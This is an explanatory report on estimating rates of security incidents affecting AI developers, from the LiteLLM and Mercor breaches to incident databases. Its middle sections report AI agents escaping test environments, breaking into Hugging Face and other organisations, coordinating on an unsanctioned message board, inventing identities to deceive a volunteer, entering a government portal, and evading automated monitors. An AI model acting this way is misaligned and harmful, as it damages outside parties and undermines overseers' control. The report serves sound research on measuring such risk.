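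LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer think the tampered scanner then ran inside LiteLLM's release system, where it could read the company's credentials for publishing software (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). They believe the attackers used those credentials on 24 March to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

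The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected passwords and keys from the machines they were installed on and sent this data to the attackers. Other AI tools include LiteLLM as a component, so the malicious versions could reach companies that had never chosen to use it.

Luck played a large part in the discovery. Trend Micro (2026) reports that a bug in the malicious code crashed infected machines, and argues that nobody would have noticed the attack otherwise. That is speculation, but if it is right, a more careful programmer would have kept the attack out of the record for some time.

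Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The news site TechCrunch reported the breach on 31 March, and Mercor confirmed it (ClaimDepot, *Mercor Data Breach*, 2026). Two days later Mercor told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code.

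Mercor's customers reacted before anyone knew how much of that was true. Meta paused its work with the company and OpenAI began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). They worried that the stolen files might reveal how they train their models. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people.

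Mercor finished its investigation in June and confirmed that the intruder had downloaded personal data. Mercor (2026) says that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That statement and the lawsuit's figure of 40,000 people could both be correct, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor also says that the effect on customers' information was very limited, but it does not specify which information, and the customers have not published their own findings. Eight months after the breach, it is therefore still unclear whether the attackers obtained any developer's training methods.

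The date of the attack also differs between accounts. The Next Web dates the malicious release to 27 March, three days too late, and attributes the same date to the lawsuit. Someone who matches records by date could count one attack twice.

### From one victim to thousands

In August 2026 the attack appeared much larger than before, because security companies had obtained files the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock (2026) analysed an archive of 433,909 files and matched 118,829 records from automated software jobs to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026) published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations. A third company, StepSecurity, counted 2,186, according to Corgea (2026).

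The Hacker News names three organisations with confirmed harm: Mercor, the security company Checkmarx and the European Commission. Attackers got into Checkmarx's code repositories and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a Commission cloud account. Mercor blames LiteLLM for its breach, while Checkmarx and the Commission's investigators trace theirs to Trivy.

| What is counted | Number | Source |
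|---|---|---|
| Named organisations harmed through LiteLLM | 1 | The Hacker News |
| Named organisations harmed through the whole campaign | 3 | The Hacker News |
| Organisations that Hudson Rock had alerted within days | Over 250 | Hudson Rock |
| Organisations in StepSecurity's analysis | 2,186 | Corgea |
| Corporate domains matched to stolen records | 2,488 | Hudson Rock |
| Organisations potentially exposed | Over 2,500 | CloudSEK |
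| Files in the archive | 433,909 | Hudson Rock |

The larger figures measure exposure. CloudSEK warns that its list does not prove that attackers compromised every organisation on it, and that "high confidence" describes only how well a record matches an organisation. Its high-confidence entry for Volkswagen, for example, has 2,242 software runs and no exposed secrets. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether any organisation had disputed its inclusion.

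Some victims are missing from the lists because many of the stolen records contain working passwords but no company name, email address or internal web address to identify their owner (GitGuardian, 2026). A record can also point to the wrong company. An email address in one record pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, although the breach was at its subsidiary, AdsWizz.

A more serious problem in counting attacks on AI infrastructure is that LiteLLM is probably wrongly blamed for most of these exposures. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the 2,500 organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out on 24 March, so only about 125 first appeared afterwards. The rest had already lost data in the five days after attackers tampered with Trivy, a general security tool with no particular connection to AI, although some may have lost more through LiteLLM later.

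Not every record reflects this correction. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the full total to LiteLLM and reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 are captured files and events, and that it had not checked how many separate jobs they represent.

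Most of the exposed organisations are also not AI companies. CloudSEK's list includes the supermarket chain Kroger, the tractor maker John Deere and the German national railway. They are relevant to forecasting how much damage an attack on an AI supplier can do, but they should not be counted as incidents in a rate for AI developers.

Three confirmed cases among 2,500 exposed organisations is a rate of 0.12%. This almost certainly underestimates how often exposure leads to harm, since some misuse of stolen keys probably goes unnoticed or undisclosed. The rate may also rise. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to keep using the stolen credentials long after the original theft.

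### A second compromise at the same supplier

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using an administrative key that someone at the company had accidentally put in a public code repository on 27 May. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not cancel the key. The attackers used it on 10 October and published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October, which PyPI quarantined in under two hours, according to GitGuardian. No source has linked this attack to the one in March.

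The incident dates from May or October, depending on whether one counts from the mistake, the first unauthorised access or the malicious release. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed the attack on the day of the release, but warned two days later that parts of its early updates were wrong or incomplete. Datasets built from first-day announcements therefore need to be checked against later updates.

LiteLLM's two compromises in one year are a poor basis for estimating the rate among AI suppliers in general, because LiteLLM attracts attention as a result of those attacks succeeding. A general rate would have to count every supplier on which AI companies depend, including the hundreds that were not compromised that year, and nobody has a list of those. The second attack is still a reason to expect more attacks on LiteLLM than on the average supplier. The British survey of businesses found that some organisations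 suffer repeated attacks, and the safeguards that LiteLLM added after March did not stop the attack in October.

A forecaster also cannot measure attacks by counting a company's own incident reports. LiteLLM has published 17 posts labelled as incident reports. Three concern the October attack, and most of the others describe software faults that involved no intruder.

Attacks can also hit an AI company's software as one target among many. According to LiteLLM, on 11 May 2026 Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including Mistral's official Python library, in a coordinated attack. This was a general software attack that happened to include an AI company, so it counts as an attack on AI infrastructure only if incidents are classified by victim rather than by cause.

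### The record on stolen weights

The table has three cases of leaked weights, but none is a confirmed theft of closed weights (those the owner keeps to itself) from a leading developer. NovelAI was a small company, Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers, and an employee of an early-access customer leaked Mistral's model.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, for how well a developer protects its model weights. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies are at or just below level 3, which should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. The news does not add a recorded theft of weights, but it makes one easier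 to imagine.

Anthropic disputes the assessment and says RAND carried it out without access to the company's internal systems. But the company expressed a similar view in a risk report in August. It said that state attackers who exploit previously unknown flaws are outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no leading developer protects its most capable models well enough.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence than it looks that no theft has happened. Copying weights may leave no visible trace, and the most likely thieves are governments, which have strong reasons to keep quiet and are the attackers these companies are least able to stop. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A record of no confirmed thefts is therefore only about twice as likely if there were no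 thefts as if there were three. The record is better evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would probably reveal themselves by trying to sell the weights or demanding a ransom.

A rival may also be able to get much of what it wants without stealing a model's weights. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights, so these campaigns do not belong in a count of stolen weights. If distillation is cheap and works well, it could reduce the number of attempts to steal them.

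### Surveys of AI security incidents

Surveys could supply the missing denominator, but there is little evidence so far. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents in a database of 32 cases. Many happened because ordinary security practices were neglected. The database is large enough to study causes, but too small to compare the risks of different kinds of company.

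Commercial surveys report higher figures. In early 2024 HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that 77% of companies had identified a breach of their AI in the past year, based on a survey of 150 security and data-science managers. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a figure of 13% for breaches of AI models or applications.

The 13% is not an annual probability either, because all 600 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a data breach. It is closer to the share of breached organisations whose AI was affected. Multiplying it by the Cyentia Institute's 9.3% annual chance of a publicly recorded incident gives about 1.2%. This estimate is crude, because the two studies define an incident differently and most breaches never become public, but it is roughly a sixtieth of HiddenLayer's figure. Most of the companies in these surveys use AI but do not develop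 it, so even a good estimate of their risk would be of little use in judging the risk to the handful of developers whose weights a government might want.

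## Cases in which AI agents gained unauthorised access

Intrusions by AI agents can leave a better record than intrusions by people, because developers usually keep transcripts of their tests. Anthropic has searched its own transcripts and published both the number of intrusions it found and the number of evaluation runs it searched, so forecasters can calculate a rate. For most other intrusions by agents, only the incident is public, without a matching count of runs.

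| Agents and victims | Access occurred | Who noticed first | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6; a third party | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | After 31 August 2026, by Anthropic |
| Three Claude models; three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in late July | 30 July 2026, by Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent; an Australian government portal | June 2026 | OpenAI, in August | September 2026, by the Australian prime minister |
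| OpenAI agents; Hugging Face and others | July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face |
| Agents in a UK government test; people and organisations online (mostly failed attempts) | 25 to 28 July 2026 | The testers, on 28 July | After 30 July 2026, by the testers |

The table is incomplete. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* also lists a Google model that reportedly entered three companies' systems during a security test, a Meta model that exploited a flaw in an outside service, and an OpenAI agent that compromised one of OpenAI's chip-design servers.

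### How the Hugging Face case changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion into part of the company's production systems by an autonomous AI agent system. The company's monitoring had detected the intruder, and its logs contained more than 17,000 events, but its staff did not know which model was involved. They assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That day, it was sensible to classify the incident as an AI-assisted attack by unknown people. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted the intrusion with earlier attacks in which AI had only helped with individual tasks.

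The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, they had found a way out of their closed test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The case therefore went from counting as an AI-assisted attack to counting as an intrusion by AI agents five days after it became public.

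On 28 July the technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had also compromised a customer's account there, though not Modal's own platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). On the same day OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It did not name the services. The incident had two victims if we count only Hugging Face and the Modal customer. If we count Hugging Face and the four accounts, it had five, or six if the Modal customer is not one of the four.

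OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and had full administrator access to one research cluster by 19 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

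Those two numbers cover only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. Agents had been using message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts focused on this activity. This sample leaves out most agents that did nothing unusual, so dividing 700 by 1,300 would not give the chance that an agent joins an attack.

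The dates of the incident depend on what counts as its start. The first message appeared on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the early activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later. The delay between occurrence and detection was thus a few days for the Hugging Face activity, but almost ten weeks from the first message to OpenAI's alert.

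The case counts as an attack on AI infrastructure because Hugging Face stores models and data that AI developers build on. It also counts as an intrusion by AI agents because no person directed it.

The intrusion at Hugging Face does not change the rate of intrusions by outsiders at the five large American developers, which stays at 0.05 per lab-year, because Hugging Face is not one of the five. OpenAI is, and counting the compromise of its research systems would double the rate to 0.10. Whether to count it depends on whether the question is limited to outsiders, since OpenAI was running the agents that broke in.

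### Anthropic's search of its logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. On 23 July, the company began by reviewing transcripts in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three different Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

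In each run, the model's task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, because the Claude models had not escaped from anything. They used a connection that someone had left open, whereas the OpenAI agents had broken out through a previously unknown software flaw. A forecaster who expects developers to fix their network settings soon, but to go on missing unknown flaws, should put the two cases in separate reference classes.

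Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed both.

The logs also contain much that a tally of three organisations leaves out. In one incident, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counts one victim, a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered, but a stricter observer could count every system that ran the code. In another incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Records of human attacks seldom include such figures. However, scanning a system is very different from trying to break into it, so one in 9,000 is not a success rate for attacks.

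The first search missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a further set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The first search had left these transcripts out, so its counts of tests and incidents were both too low. When searches are repeated, a method called capture-recapture can sometimes help to estimate how many incidents are still missing.

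### A rate per evaluation run

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 2.1 per 100,000. With so few events, the true rate could be quite different. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the expected number of incidents were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. If it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both ends by the number of runs gives:

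*0.62 ÷ 141,006 = 0.4 per 100,000 runs*

*8.77 ÷ 141,006 = 6.2 per 100,000 runs*

The first three incidents involved six runs, so the share of runs that ended in an intrusion is 6 in 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. Adding the January incident brings the total to four incidents in seven runs. The transcripts that the first search missed must then be added to the denominator, so the rate of incidents is somewhat below 2.8 per 100,000 (4 in 141,006).

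All of these intervals are too narrow, because the Poisson model assumes independent events, and these were not independent. Irregular built all the tests. Each had a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, despite a prompt stating that it had none. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The four runs against one organisation were repeats of a single exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company, so it is unsurprising that the same error occurred in more than one run.

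If one misunderstanding caused all of the incidents, the record contains only one independent event. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a ratio of about 220, compared with 14 for a count of three. The rate of such mistakes should also be measured per year that a lab spends running evaluations, rather than per evaluation run. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so it had about one and a half lab-years of exposure by July 2026. That gives 0.7 mistakes per lab-year, with an interval from 0.02 (one in fifty years) to 3.7.

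The average also combines tests with different risks. If, say, 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, then the intrusion rate was six in 1,000 for those runs and zero for the rest. The average of 4.3 per 100,000 would be far too low for the first group and too high for the second. It would also help little in forecasting next year's total, which would depend on whether somebody leaves another connection open. Running twice as many correctly isolated tests would add almost nothing to that total.

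### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then examined those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four in 481 million is 0.8 per 100 million, about 2,600 times lower than the rate of 2.1 per 100,000, but the two rates count different kinds of runs. The original runs were security tests in which a model was told to break into something and might have been able to reach the internet. The wider set also includes evaluations unrelated to security, training exercises, and logs from subagents (helpers started by another agent), so one task can produce several transcripts. In many of the transcripts, the agent had no reason to attack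 anything and no way to reach a stranger's computer. Including such transcripts lowers the rate without making anyone safer.

The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are not the right denominator either, because a web address in a transcript does not prove that the agent could visit it.

The wider search is more useful for checking the numerator, because it makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious intrusion. Some doubt remains, since finding the four known cases again is a fairly easy test for a search whose designers already knew about them. An AI model also did the second round of reading, and Anthropic found that some of its other automated monitors would have missed the most worrying incident. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The 481 million could also include milder incidents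 without contradicting Anthropic's statement.

### A much higher rate in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a far higher rate of misbehaviour in a far smaller sample. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the test within about an hour and reviewed all 122 of its runs. In ten of them (8.2%), agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). That rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 4.3 per 100,000.

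Much of the gap comes from the conditions. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, the challenge was hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The event being counted is also broader than unauthorised access. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to deceive people. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Failed attempts are not unauthorised access, so the rate of actual intrusions was lower than 8.2% and may have been zero.

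The result depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The nine runs are not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

| Record | Event counted | Count | Exposure | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | Incident | 3 | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
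| Anthropic, first search | Run with an intrusion | 6 | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, wider search | Serious incident | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| AISI, all models | Run with an unsanctioned action | 10 | 122 runs | 8,200 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Run with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 43 runs | 21,000 |

The rate differs by a factor of about ten million between the wider search and the British test, and none of the rows is a reliable guide to the next generation of models. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is better but still high. Anthropic is unsure how well results from a simulation carry over to the real world.

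### METR's count of 44 incidents

The most frequently cited total for misbehaving agents is 44, from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It includes cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Its examples of overreach include breaking out of a closed test environment and using resources that the agent was not meant to have. The total is not a count of unauthorised access, because an agent can qualify without entering anyone else's system.

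METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and public cases without enough detail.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That ratio is probably due more to how much each company publishes than to how its agents behave. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

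The count grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Each company could withdraw without public notice and could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. The total was already 44 when the report came out in May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the count does not include the July break-in. METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically. Without such a log, forecasters cannot calculate a rate from the 44 incidents and can use them only as examples of what agents do.

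### From tests to ordinary use

In the security tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, the testers had told the agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Both conditions are unusual and should raise the rate of intrusions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, and that those in an automatic mode of its coding tool would have stopped two of the three. These results are encouraging, but they concern incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

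Anthropic's account of the cause has become less reassuring. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. This matters for forecasting because a reckless model can cause incidents wherever it is used, not only in a test mistakenly left connected to the internet.

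OpenAI has called its own incident a "warning shot" and expects similar incidents to become more common as other models, including open-source ones, catch up. Users can run open-source models without safeguards, which weakens the argument that ordinary use is protected. AISI, which is more cautious, has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and says it cannot yet judge how likely the behaviour is there.

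Critics disagree about whether the tests overstate or understate how often agents will gain unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Sanjay Beri, who runs the security company Netskope, asked why OpenAI had not contained its models properly. If careless testing was the main problem, the rate should fall as testers improve. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argues instead that agents are becoming capable faster than the systems that supervise them. Many customers give their agents a broad goal and access to the real world, and the article argues that these two things are enough for an agent to cause damage.

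The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. If they were right, the public record would over-represent impressive break-ins. The theory fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because the victim reported the break-in to law enforcement and the public before OpenAI came forward.

The best evidence about other kinds of use comes from Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines, a task unrelated to hacking. But the users were the developer's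 own staff, and the agent may not have had the safeguards that customers get.

OpenAI discovered the access in August, while reviewing its models' misbehaviour, and notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a general mailbox. The 84-day delay reported in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) puts the access on about 18 June. OpenAI and the government disagree about how serious it was. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators are still examining this, and OpenAI does not mention it in its account. According to Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026), OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

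METR believes that most of the 24 public cases it collected happened during real use. Together with the Australian case, they are strong evidence that agents sometimes overstep when nobody has told them to attack. We can't estimate from these cases how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of ordinary tasks that went without incident.

A forecaster estimating the rate in ordinary use therefore has to guess how far to discount the rate from tests. The discount should be large, because the seven Claude runs that ended in an intrusion each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, probably far longer than a typical customer's session. But customers also run many sessions. If the rate per session were one ten-thousandth of Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000 runs, a company whose customers started a billion agent sessions a year would have about four intrusions a year. If it were one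 millionth, the company would have about one every 23 years.

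## What AI incident databases count

Forecasters who cannot see a company's logs can turn to public databases of AI incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fills automatically from the news. Both cover every kind of harm, from robotaxi crashes to fake celebrity endorsements. Only about 1% to 3% of recent AIID entries concern intrusions, and the AIID's rules exclude many attacks on AI infrastructure.

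### How an event enters the AIID

Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor saves it as a report and checks whether the database already covers the event. If it doesn't, and the event qualifies, the editor creates a numbered record called an incident ID. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the AIID held 6,173 reports by May 2026, or about four for each ID.

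Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions for deciding whether an event qualifies:

1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the event?
4. Did someone suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A weakness that nobody has exploited is normally an "issue", which the AIID keeps separate from incidents.

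The third question excludes most attacks on AI infrastructure. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A break-in at a company by an AI agent passes this test. The theft of model weights with a stolen password probably fails it, because the thief took an AI model but didn't use AI to get in. In one of the guide's examples, a company's AI program exposed employee data through ordinary access controls, and the guide puts this out of scope. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI's staff forum would presumably be out of scope too. Editors may depart from these rules, so the database could still include some such attacks.

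The fourth question excludes many failed intrusions. A near miss counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, and errors that stay inside a test normally don't count. An agent's failed attempt to leave a closed test environment would therefore have no entry, but an attempt that a stranger stopped, as happened in the British government's test in July, could have one.

Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about an event go under its existing ID. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* shows 16 reports under a single ID for one of Anthropic's three July disclosures. One ID can also cover several events. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database gave a single ID to a report by the research organisation Epoch AI about three events in which a testing firm's agents had interacted with its staff and website. Conversely, editors may give one ID to a campaign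 and another to a notable attack within it. The number of IDs is therefore not a count of victims, agents or causes.

Editors date an incident by when it happened if they can, and use the publication date only as a last resort. The Anthropic incident with 16 reports is dated 30 July 2026, the day the company disclosed it. Anthropic had found the intrusion in its logs by 24 July, so it must have happened before the recorded date.

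### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD monitor uses language models where the AIID uses editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The monitor collects events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
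2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (harm has happened), hazards (harm could plausibly happen) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article about the event separately, and the most common answer decides the event's label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and adds labels such as the country and the type of harm.
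5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards its monitor adds, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The lower figure fits better with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reports a six-month average of 326 a month and a peak of 435 in January 2026. In an average month, the monitor adds nearly as many entries as the AIID recorded for all of 2025.

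The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The four-day limit suits car crashes better than intrusions, whose details can emerge over months. The March attack on LiteLLM has at least two entries, one about Mercor and another about the 2,500 exposed organisations.

The Mercor entry has the opposite problem of combining two unrelated events. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* covers both the breach at Mercor and a leak of source code at Anthropic. A language model labelled both events AI incidents because they had exposed data, although its explanation described the leak as "not a hack". A forecaster could count this as one entry, two events or, since nobody broke into Anthropic, one intrusion. Under a strict reading of the AIID's rules,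 the count is probably zero, because neither event depended on anything an AI system did. The model also filed the entry under human resource management, presumably because Mercor recruits people, so a search by business function could miss it.

Other entries suggest that the monitor's criteria for AI involvement are broad. The OECD lists an unsecured database of nine million facial images at ClarityCheck, a face-search company, although the cause was a misconfiguration. It also lists a worldwide service outage that the company involved said was not caused by AI. The monitor probably captures more attacks on AI companies than the AIID does, but a forecaster would have to remove many entries like these.

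### Databases built for security

Two smaller databases focus on the security of AI systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Each study records the date, the target and, if known, the attacker, as a listing in *AI Security Reference* shows. These details are useful to forecasters, but some of the studies describe exercises by researchers, which a count of real attacks should exclude. ATLAS also selects cases to illustrate methods, so the number of studies of a method doesn't measure how often attackers use it.

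AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses in AI systems rather than intrusions. A weakness would have one entry whether attackers never used it or used it against a thousand companies.

The most relevant records may be private. MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report, but it prevents outside forecasters from seeing the reports.

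### Yearly totals

According to Stanford HAI, the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals are provisional because editors keep adding incidents from past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

No full total for 2026 exists yet. The latest ID was 1361 at the end of January, according to Atherton (2026), and 1828 in mid-November. Those 467 new IDs in nine and a half months already exceed the total for 2025, but many of the incidents happened before 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 IDs that editors added from May to July. Only 91 have incident dates in 2026, while 41 are from 2025, 12 are from earlier years and four have no date. If the same proportions held for all 467, about 290 of the incidents would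 have happened in 2026, and editors will add more for that year later.

The pace of additions depends partly on what the editors choose to research. Fifteen of the 148 IDs concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch has only 11 entries about AI agents, cybersecurity and similar misuse.

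### How few entries concern intrusions

Judging by their titles, most of those 11 entries are not intrusions of the kinds that matter here either.

| What happened | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into an AI company | 1 | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
| Borderline cases | 3 | A Meta support chatbot that enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts |
| People used AI to attack others | 3 | A ransomware operator that targeted a company's database |
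| No clear break-in | 4 | An agent that tried to delete its user's emails |

Between one and four of the 148 entries (0.7% to 2.7%) concern an intrusion by an AI agent or an attack on AI infrastructure. None covers the compromise of Mistral's software library in May. Another 76 entries (51%) fall into Atherton's groups for scams, political manipulation, sexual imagery and other misuse of synthetic media. The rest include invented legal citations and delivery robots that hit bus shelters.

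The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to sort entries in the AI Incident Database into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains. The largest domain is malicious actors. An earlier version of the tracker put 329 of that domain's 426 incidents (77%) under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The other 97 covered disinformation and surveillance as well as cyberattacks, and the repository found few cyberattacks in recent years. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

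Privacy and security is the domain closest to attacks on AI systems. In a 2025 copy of the labelled data, it contained 12 of the 215 incidents then recorded for 2024, or 6%. Some of those will be privacy failures with no intruder. But the share of intrusions could also be higher than 6%, because the model assigns each incident to a single domain and could put a break-in by an AI agent under malicious actors or AI system safety instead.

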